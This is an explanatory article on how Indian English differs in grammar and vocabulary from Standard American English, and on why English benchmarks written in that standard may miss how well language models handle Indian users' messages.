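# Indian English and Language Model Benchmarks: What Tests in Standard American or British English Miss

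## Indian English and what an English benchmark score measures

Indian English is the range of English that people in India use, from edited prose close to British English to informal speech far from it. In an invented example, an office message might read, "Sir has preponed the meeting to Monday itself, so kindly revert today. Budget is 12 lakh only, no?" An American colleague would write, "The boss moved the meeting up to Monday, so please reply today. The budget is just 1.2 million rupees, right?"

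The two messages mean the same thing, but a reader who knows only American English could misunderstand the first. They might take *revert* to mean "go back to an earlier state", and they may not know *lakh*, the Indian word for one hundred thousand. Linguists call a form of a language that a community shares a variety, without implying any ranking. American, Australian and Indian English are all varieties. A feature is any describable trait of a variety, such as the closing "no?" in the first message.

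People all over the world ask questions in English to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models mostly in Standard American English (SAE), the edited English of American textbooks and newspapers, so the published scores may not show how well a model handles a message in Indian English.

### Who uses English in India

Two people chosen at random from India's population have different native languages about 91 percent of the time, and English is one of the few languages they may share. English came to India with British trade and rule. It kept its official status after independence in 1947 largely because states with few Hindi speakers, above all Tamil Nadu, resisted Hindi as the sole official language. The central government still uses both languages. Scroll.in's *Surging Hindi, shrinking South Indian languages* describes English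 as the link language between the states and the language of the country's elite.

The position of English in India is strongest in the law. Under Article 348(1) of *The Constitution of India*, all proceedings in the Supreme Court and in every High Court are in English until Parliament legislates otherwise. The rest of the clause, which Indian Kanoon's *Article 348(1) in Constitution of India* reproduces, requires the authoritative text of every bill, act, ordinance, rule and by-law to be in English. The law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, cited the article in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of Parliament, when a member asked about the predominance of English in the High Courts. With the president's approval, however, courts in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh also use Hindi.

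Higher education relies on English nearly as much. For *Mother Tongue and English*, LaDousa and Davis (2026) interviewed and observed students at three elite institutions: the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, Delhi University and Jawaharlal Nehru University. The students spoke and wrote English very well and thought their job prospects depended on it, yet they described it as "foreign" and "alien". The English-language press routinely uses Indian number words. For example, *The India We Miss*, an extract in Open from a book by Rohit Saran, includes the sentence "Nearly 2 crore more Indians knew English than Bengali" (a crore is ten million).

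In the 2011 census, the latest official count of speakers, 259,678 people gave English as their mother tongue, a number that Census of India's *Language* (2018) prints in the Indian style, as 2,59,678. Another 83 million or so named English as their second language and 46 million as their third. In total, about 129 million people, 10.6 percent of the population, reported speaking English, and roughly one in five hundred of them had it as a first language. Tamil speakers were the largest group among those who also knew English, at 19 percent by Saran's account, followed by Hindi speakers. So nearly everyone who speaks Indian English speaks at least one other Indian language, and which one varies a good deal.

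The total is soft in both directions. According to the training slides in Census of India's *Filling up of the Household Schedule*, enumerators wrote down at most two languages besides the mother tongue, so a person whose English ranked fourth dropped out of the count. On the other side, "proficiency" meant conversation. Someone who could speak and follow English counted even if they could not read or write it, which matters here because benchmarks consist of written text. Nobody tested the answers, and enumerators had instructions not to dispute them. (They also had instructions that English is not a foreign language, a point on which the students at the three universities would have argued.)

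Surveys that ask other questions produce quite different figures. *Indianisation of English as a Language* (Vishal, 2025) cites a 2019 survey by the newspaper Mint and the research firm CMIE in which only about 6 percent of Indians claimed any English. It also cites findings that 28 percent of men and 17 percent of women have at least some English. A 2005 household survey found the same shares, with just 5 percent of men and 3 percent of women speaking it fluently. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in what people take "speaking English" to mean. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on dialects in language technology, says that countries such as India have more English speakers than the United States. The census does not support this for India alone, since the United States has well over 300 million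 residents and most of them speak English.

Better census data on languages will not be available for some time. Enumerators will visit most of India between January 25 and February 28, 2027 (Business Standard, *Population Census to be held from Jan 25 to Feb 28, 2027*, 2026). They will again ask about mother tongue and other languages known (PTI in The Pioneer, *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste*, 2026). The language tables from the 2011 census did not appear until 2018.

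None of these figures measures how many people type English to a language model, which is the group that matters for benchmarks. *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language* (Chandrasekhar, 2026), written for a government-backed translation project, cites an industry survey in which 57 percent of urban internet users preferred regional-language content to English content. Even if only a quarter of the people in the census total wrote to a model in English, they would number more than thirty million.

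### What a benchmark is, and whose English it uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, known as items, with an answer key. The tester puts each item to the model, compares the reply with the key and reports the accuracy, the percentage of items the model got right:

accuracy = 100 × (number of correct answers) / (number of items)

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known English benchmarks, has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for American exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions are therefore mostly written in the English of American examiners.

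OpenAI evaluated GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on MMLU questions written in Standard American English (SAE). Joshi and colleagues cite this example and observe that the standard benchmarks behind claims about a model's English consist primarily of SAE. Harder tests have since replaced MMLU in announcements of new models, but making questions harder does not change the variety of English they are written in.

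A benchmark can end up in SAE without anyone choosing it on purpose. People who write items use the English they learned at school, people who collect items take what is plentiful online, and the developer reports the result simply as "English". The Bender rule, a norm in the field, requires a paper to name the language of its test data, even when that language is English. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state the dialect too. Until that is common practice, a reader who sees "English: 90%" should assume SAE, or something near it.

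Tests designed to cover dialects only partly cover Indian English. In one task from DIALECTBENCH, a collection of such tests, a model must label texts as British, American or generic English, with no Indian label. *DiaLLM* (2026), a paper on adapting models to British, Indian and Australian English, reports that BESSTIE is the only existing English dialect benchmark with tests specific to those three varieties. BESSTIE covers two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and detecting sarcasm. These are a small part of what people use models for, which may include drafting a contract or checking a tax calculation.

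### The variety gap

The quantity of interest is the difference that the variety makes to a model's accuracy on one and the same task:

variety gap = accuracy in standard English − accuracy in the other variety

The variety gap is measured in percentage points. If a model answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly in SAE and 810 in Indian English, its gap is 84 − 81 = 3 points. A gap of zero means the variety made no difference to the score, and a negative gap means the model did better in Indian English.

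The gap between a model's performance on Indian English and on standard American or British English depends on the text. An Indian Supreme Court judgment may contain few features that an American editor would notice, while a message between friends may have one in every clause. How often a variety's features occur in a text is called feature density, and a gap too small to notice on the judgment could be large on the message. The gap could also differ by task, since misreading *lakh* ruins an arithmetic answer but may not affect a decision about whether a hotel review is favorable.

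The cleanest way to measure the gap is a paired test. Each item appears in both varieties, with the same content, the same options and the same correct answer, and only the language differs. Pairing also reveals something that the two totals conceal. Call *b* the number of items that the model gets right only in SAE, *c* the number it gets right only in Indian English, and *n* the number of items. Then

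variety gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

because the items it gets right in both varieties, or wrong in both, cancel out. The model above might have *b* = 45 and *c* = 15. Another model might have *b* = 130 and *c* = 100. Both have a gap of 3 points, but rewording the question turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, on 60 items for the first model and on 230 for the second. Some of those reversals would happen anyway, since models can answer the same question differently on different tries. Even so, a user of the second model has more reason to worry about phrasing.

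An unpaired test compares texts from two countries, say American hotel reviews with Indian ones. The material is authentic, which is a real advantage, but the reviews differ in more than language. Indian guests may write about different things (power cuts, vegetarian kitchens), they may be blunter or more polite, and their reviews may be longer. Suppose a model judges 90 percent of the American reviews correctly and 82 percent of the Indian ones. To find out how much of the 8-point difference is due to the variety, one would have to rewrite the Indian reviews in SAE and test the model on those as well. The difference then splits in two:

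observed difference = (American reviews − Indian reviews in SAE) + (Indian reviews in SAE − Indian reviews as written)

where each term stands for the model's accuracy on those texts. If the rewritten reviews come out at 87 percent, then 3 points are due to content and 5 to the variety. Without the rewritten set there is no way to tell. The error can run the other way too: if the Indian reviews happened to be easier, the observed difference could be zero while the variety gap was 5 points.

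Paired tests have two weaknesses. A person or program has to write the second version, and a careless rewrite can change the meaning or put more Indian English features into a sentence than any Indian writer would. The rewrite also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so a question from an American licensing exam is still about American practice, and few people in Chennai would ever ask it. As a result, tests rarely combine a careful comparison with realistic questions.

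### Variety, knowledge of India and errors in the test

Even a well-made set of Indian questions can produce a low score for reasons unrelated to Indian English. For example, a test might ask in SAE, "In what language do India's High Courts conduct their proceedings?" A model that answers "Hindi" has a gap in its knowledge of India that rewording the question will not fix. If a model answers this version correctly but gets "High Court cases are happening in which language?" wrong, the Indian English wording caused the error.

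Suppose a test asks which language India's higher courts use, and the answer key is "English only". A model that answers English, with Hindi also used in the High Courts of four states, is right but loses the point because of an error in the test. Such errors are an obvious risk when the people who write the key have little direct knowledge of India or translate items in bulk. A better model may lose more points this way because it is more likely to know the exception.

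A model can lose points because of the variety of English, a gap in its knowledge, or an error in the answer key, and each problem needs a different remedy. A developer can train the model on more text in Indian English or on more facts about India, but neither will raise the score if the key is wrong. In principle, the causes are easy to tell apart. If the model answers correctly once the question is rewritten in Standard American English, the variety caused the error. If the rewrite fails but the model succeeds once the tester supplies the relevant fact, the model lacked that knowledge. If people who know the subject agree with the model rather than the key, the key needs correcting.

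Vocabulary blurs the line between language variety and knowledge. *Lakh* can be replaced with "hundred thousand" without losing anything. *Panchayat* is harder to separate from knowledge, because even if it is replaced with "village council", a question about a panchayat's powers still requires knowing what Indian village councils may do. A workable rule is to count a word as part of the variety if replacing it with a Standard American English equivalent leaves the question just as answerable, and to count any difficulty that remains after the replacement as knowledge.

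The first question is whether models do worse when the same task is given in Indian English, and by how much. The second is whether the standard tests would show any gap. A benchmark with only SAE items gives the same score whether the gap is zero or twenty points, because it contains no Indian English. A benchmark with a few Indian English items may still miss a modest gap, because scores also vary by chance.

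## The grammar and vocabulary of Indian English

Some features of Indian English only look odd to outsiders, while others change what a sentence means. An American editor would cut the *-ing* from "We are knowing each other", but nobody would misunderstand it. An American would see nothing to correct in "I was there yesterday only" and would take it to mean "yesterday and on no other day", though the speaker may mean "just yesterday". San José State University, in a guide for instructors, describes Indian Englishes as mostly intelligible to other English speakers but warns that misunderstandings arise. Features that are merely odd should cause a model to miss few test items, but a model can miss an item when a feature changes the meaning of a sentence that looks normal.

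### The atlas and the corpora

The broadest record of grammar is the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, or eWAVE, a free online database that linguists in Freiburg began designing in 2008. Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in their *Introduction* to the atlas, describe how it came about. With the help of specialists, the team drew up a questionnaire of 235 grammatical features and sent it to experts on each variety. In all, 83 people contributed, and the atlas now covers 77 varieties, pidgins and creoles (the last two being new languages that grew out of contact with English). For each feature the expert chose one of six marks:

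- A: the feature is pervasive or obligatory
- B: it is neither pervasive nor extremely rare
- C: it exists but is extremely rare
- D: the variety lacks it
- X: the question does not apply, given how the variety's grammar works
- ?: no information

To compare features across the whole atlas, the editors compute two percentages. With *A*, *B* and *C* standing for the number of varieties that have each mark,

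attestation = 100 × (*A* + *B* + *C*) / 77

pervasiveness = 100 × (*A* + 0.6*B* + 0.3*C*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Some questions keep the word order of a statement, as in "What he wants?" In eWAVE, this feature is rated A in 32 varieties, B in 16 and C in 8. It is attested in 56 of 77 varieties (73 percent), and its pervasiveness is 44/56 (79 percent), so it is widespread and usually frequent where it occurs. The editors admit that the weights used to calculate pervasiveness are a matter of judgment, partly because their experts did not all draw the line between A and B in the same place.

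One linguist, Devyani Sharma, provided the Indian English ratings. Kortmann and colleagues warn that most ratings reflect an individual expert's judgment, and that a single label such as "Indian English" hides regional variation in a very large community.

All 235 features in eWAVE concern grammar. Pronouns (47 features), noun phrases (40) and tense and aspect (33) make up about half the list, and the other nine areas include negation, agreement and word order. eWAVE does not cover vocabulary, spelling, numbers or politeness. In a message such as "Sir has preponed the meeting, kindly revert about the 12 lakh", software that generates Indian English from eWAVE features alone would never produce *Sir*, *preponed*, *kindly*, *revert* or *lakh*.

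Corpora, which are searchable collections of text, record English that Indians have written and spoken. The Kolhapur Corpus holds about a million words of English printed in India in 1978. S. V. Shastri and colleagues modeled it on existing collections of American and British print from 1961 so that researchers could compare the three. ICE-India, the Indian part of the International Corpus of English, dates from the 1990s and is about the same size, but 60 percent of it is speech. *Embedded Wh-Questions in L2 English in India* (Stringer 2015) describes its contents, which range from telephone calls to parliamentary debates and cross-examinations in court. The speakers had all lived in India and been educated in English, so the corpus represents fluent users. Both corpora predate messaging apps, where people's writing is probably closer to how they write to a chatbot.

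Lange (2012), in *The Syntax of Spoken Indian English*, studied how speakers use tags, emphasis and word order in conversation, and marked ten features in 100 ICE-India transcripts. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, used her transcripts to train and test software that detects features of Indian English. They also labeled 367 more examples, covering 22 features in total. For each feature they wrote short pairs of sentences, one with the feature and one in standard American or British English. These pairs are a convenient source of paraphrases.

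Demszky and colleagues' list mostly agrees with eWAVE, but this is weaker support than it looks, because Sharma supplied the eWAVE ratings and is the second author of the 2020 paper, and some of the same sentences appear in both. The two conflict on the extra *a* or *an*. eWAVE rates it D, meaning that Indian English lacks it, yet three of the five pairs that Demszky and colleagues wrote for superfluous articles contain one, including "She has a business experience". Perhaps Sharma regarded such cases as stray when she filled in the questionnaire. A model may well encounter features that eWAVE rates D.

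### The main grammatical features

The table gives the Indian English mark wherever the source is an eWAVE rating.

| Feature | Example | Standard English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive with verbs for states | We are knowing each other | We know each other | eWAVE: A |
| Progressive for habits | Only dry-cleaning clothes are coming | Only clothes for dry-cleaning come in | eWAVE: A |
| Missing third-person *-s* | My brother say… | My brother says… | eWAVE: C |
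| Missing *the* | Here I'm not working in kitchen | Here I'm not working in the kitchen | eWAVE: A |
| Extra *the* | Sometimes they ask the questions | Sometimes they ask questions | eWAVE: A |
| Missing *a* | What about getting girl from India? | What about getting a girl from India? | eWAVE (example only) |
| Omitted object | We have two tailors who can make for us | We have two tailors who can make clothes for us | eWAVE: A |
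| Fronted object | Not so much adjustment I have to make | I don't have to make so much adjustment | eWAVE: A |
| Plural question words | who-all, where-all | which people, which places | eWAVE: A |
| Doubled question words | who-who | which people | eWAVE: A |
| Statement order in a direct question | What you are doing? | What are you doing? | Demszky and colleagues |
| Question order in an embedded question | I don't know now what are they doing | I don't know now what they are doing | Demszky and colleagues |
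| Invariant tag | The children are playing outside, isn't it? | The children are playing outside, aren't they? | Demszky and colleagues |
| *Only* for emphasis | I was there yesterday only | I was there just yesterday | Demszky and colleagues |
| *Itself* for emphasis | He is doing engineering in Delhi itself | He is doing engineering in Delhi | Demszky and colleagues |
| *Is there* after the noun | Every year inflation is there | Every year there is inflation | Demszky and colleagues |
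| Missing preposition | I went another school | I went to another school | Demszky and colleagues |
| Extra *as* | If they can be called as Indo-Europeans | If they can be called Indo-Europeans | Stringer, from ICE-India |

**Progressives.** Indian English can use *-ing* with verbs for states, such as *know*, *have* and *own*, which rarely take it in standard English. The meaning stays clear, because "knowing" someone is not an activity that could be under way at the moment. eWAVE records this use to some degree in 49 of its 77 varieties. Indian English can also use the progressive for habits, which is easier to misunderstand. An Indian speaker who says "she is getting nightmares" may mean "she gets nightmares", but in standard English the sentence can mean that the nightmares began recently.

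**Questions.** Textbooks long described Indian English questions as the reverse of standard ones. In standard English, the verb moves ahead of the subject in a direct question ("Where does he work?") but stays after it in an embedded question, one inside another sentence ("I asked him where he works"). The linguist Rakesh Bhatt argued that colloquial Indian English does the opposite in both cases. He treated a grammar as a ranked set of rules in which a lower rule gives way to a higher one. Roughly, the three relevant rules are: put the question word in its own slot at the front, move nothing, and fill the slot that introduces an embedded clause. Standard English ranks them in that order, and on Bhatt's account colloquial Indian English reverses it.

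Stringer found little evidence for this scheme. Bhatt had shown 27 people a list of 24 sentences, six of them with an embedded question in the disputed word order, and asked whether an Indian or a British speaker was likely to produce each one. For those six, 81 percent of the answers were "Indian". This establishes that people associate the order with India, but not that Indians always use it.

Stringer then searched the spoken part of ICE-India. Of 1,539 questions with the verb ahead of the subject, 1,439 were direct and only 100 embedded. A smaller search, for *what*, *how* and *who* with *he*, *she* or *they*, covered both word orders, so the two can be compared. The subject came first in 29 of 96 direct questions ("What they will give in breakfast in your college") and in 42 of 43 embedded ones. Most questions of both kinds therefore followed the standard pattern, though a sizeable minority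 of the direct ones did not. In Andreas Sedlatschek's 2009 study of Indian newspapers, broadcasts and student essays, whose counts Stringer reports, embedded questions also mostly followed the standard pattern, with the verb first in only 13 of 135.

Stringer suggests that the textbook account lasted so long because educated listeners notice the unusual forms and forget the rest. Parents similarly report that their children say *goed* and *drawed* all the time, when a count of 11,500 sentences put the average error rate at 4 percent. One objection is that Bhatt was describing colloquial speech, while ICE-India includes only people with an English-medium education. That is a fair point about Indian English as a whole, but it matters less for language models, since the people who write to them in English are probably more like the ICE-India speakers.

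Word order in questions makes little difference to a reader's understanding. "What you are doing?" has only one meaning, and Belfast speakers also depart from standard word order, as in "They asked me had I read *War and Peace*". At worst, a model might mistake "How they are connected with the rest of the universe" for a heading, and it would probably explain the connection anyway.

*Who-all* and *who-who* ask for a list. A model that read "Who-who came?" as a typing error might answer with one name.

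According to *Tag Questions and Gender in Indian English* (2020), speakers use standard tags such as "aren't they?" as well as *isn't it*, *no* or *na*, which stay the same whatever the sentence. These are harmless at the end of a sentence, but *no* in the middle can look like a correction. Demszky and colleagues list the sentence "the store is around the corner, no, by the post office", which they paraphrase as "the store is around the corner by the post office". An American would think the speaker had changed their mind, and would wrongly answer no if asked whether the store is around the corner.

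***Only* and *itself*.** Speakers put both words after whatever they want to stress. Lange attributes such patterns to contact with other South Asian languages. Hindi, for instance, has a particle, *hi*, that follows the word it stresses and can mean "only" or add plain emphasis. *Itself* can cause minor misunderstandings. An American would take "in Delhi itself" to mean the city proper, not its suburbs, and would confidently answer "no" if asked whether the college is in a suburb, though the speaker never implied that.

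*Only* is more difficult because Indians also use it in the standard way. One ICE-India speaker says that a hospital "is for ladies only", meaning that it serves no one else, so a model cannot treat every final *only* as emphasis. People have difficulty too. When one author of the 2020 paper independently relabeled a tenth of the examples for all the features, agreement with the first labels was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In Lange's transcripts, the software misclassified the fragment "we possess only" as emphasis. The researchers checked the context and found an ordinary *only* in an unfinished sentence.

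**Fronting.** The recorded examples of fronting are rarely ambiguous, although English uses word order to show who did what to whom, and moving the object to the front could in principle reverse a sentence's meaning. In "tomorrow this cake you have to try", the cake can only be the thing being tried. "My father, he works for a mining company" is also clear, and many Americans would say it themselves.

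In conversation, a listener can easily supply an omitted object. "He didn't give me" is clear if the two people have been talking about a key. Benchmark items often arrive without a conversation, so the reader has to guess. Tamaredo's *The conventionalization of performance preferences* studies omitted pronouns in general, in Indian and Singapore English. Its opening example, from Singapore, lacks a subject: "No doesn't sound familiar."

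Readers can usually fill in missing prepositions just as easily. An exception is "I went one year there". Demszky and colleagues gloss it as "I went there for one year", but a reader of standard American or British English could take it to mean a single visit in some particular year. Extra prepositions, as in "discuss about the plan", don't change the meaning.

Omitting an article usually leaves the meaning clear, as in "in kitchen", but omitting the *a* in "a few" changes the meaning from some to hardly any. Demszky and colleagues wrote a sentence containing "we had lot of time", without the *a* of "a lot". The same omission would turn "I have a few doubts" into "I have few doubts". In India, *doubt* commonly means a question, so a student who writes "I have few doubts about this chapter" may be asking for help, but an American teacher would conclude that the student had understood it.

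### Two sentences in which the standard reading fails

The first comes from Demszky and colleagues' examples of *only*:

*You get on the train and buy the ticket there only.*

Suppose a test includes the question "Can a passenger buy a ticket before boarding?" with the options yes, no, and cannot tell. A reader of standard English takes *only* to mean that passengers buy tickets on the train and nowhere else, so the answer is no. The paper's paraphrase, however, ends "buy the ticket there too", meaning that the passenger boards and then buys the ticket in the same place. The station may or may not also have a ticket office, so the right answer is "cannot tell". With the standard reading, a traveler might not look for a ticket office, and a model summarizing the advice would add a restriction that the speaker never mentioned.

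The second sentence has a progressive:

*They are teasing the new children when they join.*

Indian English can use the progressive for a habit, as in "they are teasing the new children when they join". Demszky and colleagues give the standard version as "they tease the new children when they join", which implies that some children have already been teased. In standard English, a progressive followed by a *when* clause often describes a future arrangement, as in "We are meeting the new children when they arrive", so the teasing could be misread as a plan. If a school used a model to sort complaints into "has happened" and "may happen", a model that made this mistake would put the complaint in the wrong group.

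A sensible reader might reject the standard reading of the second sentence, because people seldom announce a plan to tease children. The ticket sentence has no such clue, since many trains do sell tickets only on board. How much harm a feature does therefore depends on whether the mistaken reading is both grammatical and plausible.

### Vocabulary

Words have no equivalent of eWAVE. The reference works are usage guides and dictionaries, such as the handbook *Indian and British English*, by Nihalani, Tongue and Hosali (1979), and Carls's *A Dictionary of Indian English* (2017). Both are in the bibliography of Leuckert, Lange and colleagues (2023), *Indian Englishes in the Twenty-First Century*. Some of the best-known items are these:

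| Word or phrase | Invented example | Standard American English | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepone | They preponed the exam | They moved the exam to an earlier date | None |
| do the needful | Please do the needful | Please do what is necessary | None |
| revert | Kindly revert by Friday | Please reply by Friday | Change it back by Friday |
| intimate | Intimate the bank before you travel | Notify the bank before you travel | Drop the bank a hint |
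| out of station | The doctor is out of station | The doctor is out of town | The doctor has left a station |
| doubt | I have a doubt about question 4 | I have a question about question 4 | I think question 4 is wrong |
| pass out | She passed out in 2019 | She graduated in 2019 | She fainted in 2019 |
| fresher | We are hiring freshers | We are hiring new graduates | We are hiring first-year students |
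| co-brother | My co-brother owns the shop | My wife's sister's husband owns the shop | My brother owns the shop |
| bandh | There is a bandh tomorrow | A protest will shut down the city tomorrow | None, but the reader may be lost |

*Prepone* was coined on the model of *postpone*, and anyone who knows *postpone* can work out what it means. "Do the needful" is British office English that fell out of fashion in Britain but stayed in use in India. It sounds quaint to outsiders but is clear. "Out of station" goes back to colonial officials, who called the place where they were posted a station.

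Familiar words used with an Indian English meaning mislead readers more than unfamiliar words do. A reader who has never seen *bandh* can look it up or ask, but one who sees *revert* or *doubt* already has a meaning in mind and reads on. The rest of the sentence usually makes the intended meaning clear. For example, nobody who reads "She passed out in 2019 with first-class marks" will think she fainted. A short request may not give enough context. "Kindly revert the changes" asks a programmer to undo the work, while "Kindly revert on the changes" asks for an opinion on it.

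Indian English has kinship terms for relationships that American English describes with a longer phrase. A *cousin-brother* is a male cousin, and a *co-brother* is the husband of one's wife's sister. Speakers may also call unrelated elders *uncle* and *auntie*. The choice of term is usually a matter of manners, but it matters legally in a question about who inherits a house, because a brother may have a claim when a co-brother has none.

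School and college vocabulary overlaps heavily with British usage but differs in places. Children are in the *tenth standard* rather than tenth grade, students who entered in the same year are *batchmates*, and *tuition* means private coaching after school, so a parent who complains about the cost of tuition may not be paying college fees.

Loanwords from Indian languages are concentrated in food, politics and law. A *dharna* is a sit-in, a *gherao* is a protest in which a crowd surrounds an official until the official gives in, and a *lathi-charge* is a police charge against a crowd with long sticks. A question that uses one of these words can normally be answered just as well when an American English phrase replaces it, so under the rule in the previous section the words count as part of the variety rather than as knowledge of India.

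*Eve-teasing* consists of two ordinary English words, but Indian newspapers and police use it to mean the sexual harassment of women in public places. A model that took the term literally would mistake a report of a crime for a report of a joke.

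## What World Englishes research predicts for language models

How well a language model handles Indian English depends on how often people use the variety's features and in what kinds of text. World Englishes, the branch of linguistics that treats English as many varieties with their own norms, has studied both since the early 1980s. This research leads to fairly definite, testable predictions about where a model should make mistakes.

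### The three circles

Braj Kachru, an Indian-born linguist at the University of Illinois, sorted the countries that use English into three circles. In the Inner Circle, which includes Britain, the United States and Australia, most people speak English as their first language. Outer Circle countries, such as India, Nigeria and Singapore, use English in government, courts and universities alongside strong local languages. In the Expanding Circle, which includes China and Egypt, English has no official role and people learn it mainly for international use.

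Kachru's circles largely match an older division into native-language, second-language and foreign-language countries, but Kachru differed on who sets the norms. *Norms, Models, and Identities* groups India with the United States and Britain as countries that provide norms, while China and Egypt depend on norms from elsewhere. A teacher in Cairo will probably correct a student who writes "I am having two brothers", while a teacher in Delhi may well say it too.

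Kachru also warns that users of English confuse the norm they believe they follow with how they actually use the language. An Indian editor may sincerely say she writes British English and still send messages full of *only* and *no*. Test builders should therefore collect what people write rather than rely on asking them which English they use.

Schneider (2003), in *The Dynamics of New Englishes*, objects that the circles classify whole countries, so they hide the Indians who grow up speaking English. Kachru's distinction between native speakers by birth and native speakers by use partly addresses this. Only about one in five hundred of India's English speakers is a native speaker by birth, but a lawyer who has argued in English every day for thirty years would count as one by use. A more serious limitation for benchmarks is that the circles do not measure how far a text is from SAE. A Supreme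 Court judgment and a teenager's text message can both come from the Outer Circle, but the judgment is much closer to SAE.

### How a colonial variety acquires its own norms

Schneider argues that English has gone through the same five phases wherever colonists took it, though at different speeds:

1. *Foundation.* English speakers arrive as settlers, soldiers or traders. A few local people learn English to trade or interpret, and the newcomers pick up local place names.
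2. *Exonormative stabilization* (exonormative means taking the norm from abroad). Educated British English is the unquestioned standard. Settlers adopt words for plants, animals and customs, and local people who know English gain status from it.
3. *Nativization.* Ties with Britain loosen, often around independence. Many more local people use English, and they change its grammar as well as its vocabulary. Conservative speakers write to the newspapers to complain.
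4. *Endonormative stabilization.* The community accepts a norm of its own, even in formal writing.
5. *Differentiation.* Regional and social dialects develop within the new variety.

During nativization, a new usage tends to spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people prefer it at first, then it catches on quickly, and eventually nearly everyone uses it and it becomes a rule. These changes often begin when a single common word takes an unusual pattern, as in *resemble to someone*.

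Schneider's 2003 case studies ranged from Fiji to New Zealand but left out India. In *Postcolonial English* (2007), he put India in phase 3 with some signs of phase 4. Joybrato Mukherjee, in *Steady States in the Evolution of New Englishes* (2007), thought India had largely reached phase 4. He described its English as an equilibrium in which speakers keep producing local forms, but their loyalty to the inherited British norm roughly offsets this tendency.

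This disagreement has little effect on what a model should find difficult today, because both views hold that formal Indian prose is still fairly close to British English. It matters more for the future, because if India is still moving toward phase 4, more local forms should enter formal writing, and a benchmark built from this year's newspapers will become outdated sooner than it would under Mukherjee's equilibrium.

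Schneider's mechanism only partly fits India. It depends on settlers staying for good and coming to share an identity with the local population, but few of the British stayed in India. Schneider acknowledges that the settlers' side of the process is weaker in colonies founded for trade or exploitation. Indians have learned English mostly at school, and one scheme he cites classifies the Indian case as "scholastic" for that reason. School English tends to follow the written standard, which is another reason to expect Indian and British prose to look alike.

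### Errors or norms?

The British grammarian Randolph Quirk thought this way of looking at English was misleading teachers. In *Language Varieties and Standard Language*, the text of a lecture to language teachers in Japan, Quirk (1989) calls it "dangerously mistaken" to treat learners' errors as evidence of new varieties, especially where teachers then abandon Standard English as the model. He separates ethnopolitical labels for varieties from linguistic ones. The distinction is awkward for a term like "Indian English", since a country can have its own name for its English without everyone there sharing a grammar. Quirk worried that learners would lose access to international communication if they never learned the standard.

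Kachru replied in *Liberation linguistics and the Quirk Concern* (1991). In his 1996 article he also rejects what he calls the Cassandra myth, the idea that variation is a sign of decay that native speakers must control. He points out that most conversations in English take place between people who use it as an additional language, such as Nigerians and Indians, and that learners already hear mostly local models of English. He recalls that in 1995 Prince Charles called American English, in which most benchmarks are now written, "very corrupting".

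Quirk is right that some of what Indians write is learner's English, as in any country where millions of people are still learning, but that doesn't mean all of it is. Lowenberg, in *Non-Native Varieties of English* (1986), defines nativization as *systematic* change that results from using English in new social settings and in contact with other languages. This suggests that a form belongs to the variety if fluent speakers share it and keep using it, and is a learner's error if it fades as people's English improves.

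Devyani Sharma, who supplied eWAVE's Indian ratings, ran more or less this test on Indian English speakers in the United States, in *Dialect Stabilization and Speaker Awareness in Non-Native Varieties of English* (2005). Missing past-tense marking, missing forms of *be* and missing agreement, as in "she say", followed a learner's pattern and became rarer among more proficient speakers. But every speaker used articles in unusual ways to some extent, and Sharma described this as an emerging system, although proficiency still affected how much each person did it. The eWAVE marks are consistent with this, with a C for the missing *-s* and an A for the missing *the*, but Sharma gave those marks herself, so they aren't independent evidence.

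Quirk's and Kachru's views lead to different ways of scoring Indian English on a benchmark. Suppose a test of grammatical judgment labels "She is owning two cars" as incorrect. The label is right under Quirk's view, but under Kachru's it is wrong in a test of Indian English, and a model that accepts the sentence loses a point because of an error in the answer key. The same problem arises with software that grades essays or screens job applications, where the person who wrote the sentence is penalized.

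Whether linguists call a feature of Indian English an error or a norm hardly affects the answer key of a comprehension test, because a model has to understand "Buy the ticket there only" as the writer meant it either way. But it does affect which texts belong in the test. A developer who counts all English from India as Indian English will include beginners' mistakes, and will probably measure a much larger performance gap than one who includes only the prose of educated writers. Two tests made in good faith could therefore differ by several points.

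The linguist David Crystal, commenting on an earlier paper by Quirk, agreed that standard English is important but noted how quickly any discussion of standards becomes one about social identity. Labeling an Indian English sentence "incorrect" in a benchmark raises the same problem. A workable compromise is to label it "standard in India, nonstandard in the United States" and tell the model which norm applies. That would also serve the Indian student Quirk had in mind, who may want an American admissions office to see nothing unusual in their English.

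Without such an instruction, models probably apply something like Quirk's rule, with an American standard instead of a British one. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Christian Mair reports that standard American English dominated formal model output in his own experiments.

### Who uses which features, and where

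Sharma's results show that two Indians may share some features of English and not others. Class accounts for part of the difference. Bhatt (2015) relays an argument that India's middle class has access to varieties close to the global norm, while the lower classes speak less prestigious ones. Indian English ranges from the English of a High Court judge to what Kachru lists as Bazaar English, a basic spoken form used for buying and selling. Few benchmark writers would think to include Bazaar English, and few of its speakers type long questions to a chatbot, though more could use chatbots as voice interfaces spread.

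Region matters too, though perhaps less than expected. Leuckert and colleagues think Indian English is unlikely to develop completely uniformly, given India's size and linguistic diversity. But in their corpora, some features are beginning to spread beyond the places where they arose, including between speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and speakers of the Dravidian languages of the south, such as Tamil. A test whose writers all came from Delhi would be incomplete for Chennai but still of some use.

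The frequency of Indian English features also depends on register, the kind of language that suits a situation, such as a news report or a chat between friends. Chandrika Balasubramanian's *Register Variation in Indian English* (2009) shows this by comparing several kinds of spoken and written text. A list of features is therefore a poor guide to any particular text, which will lack most of them.

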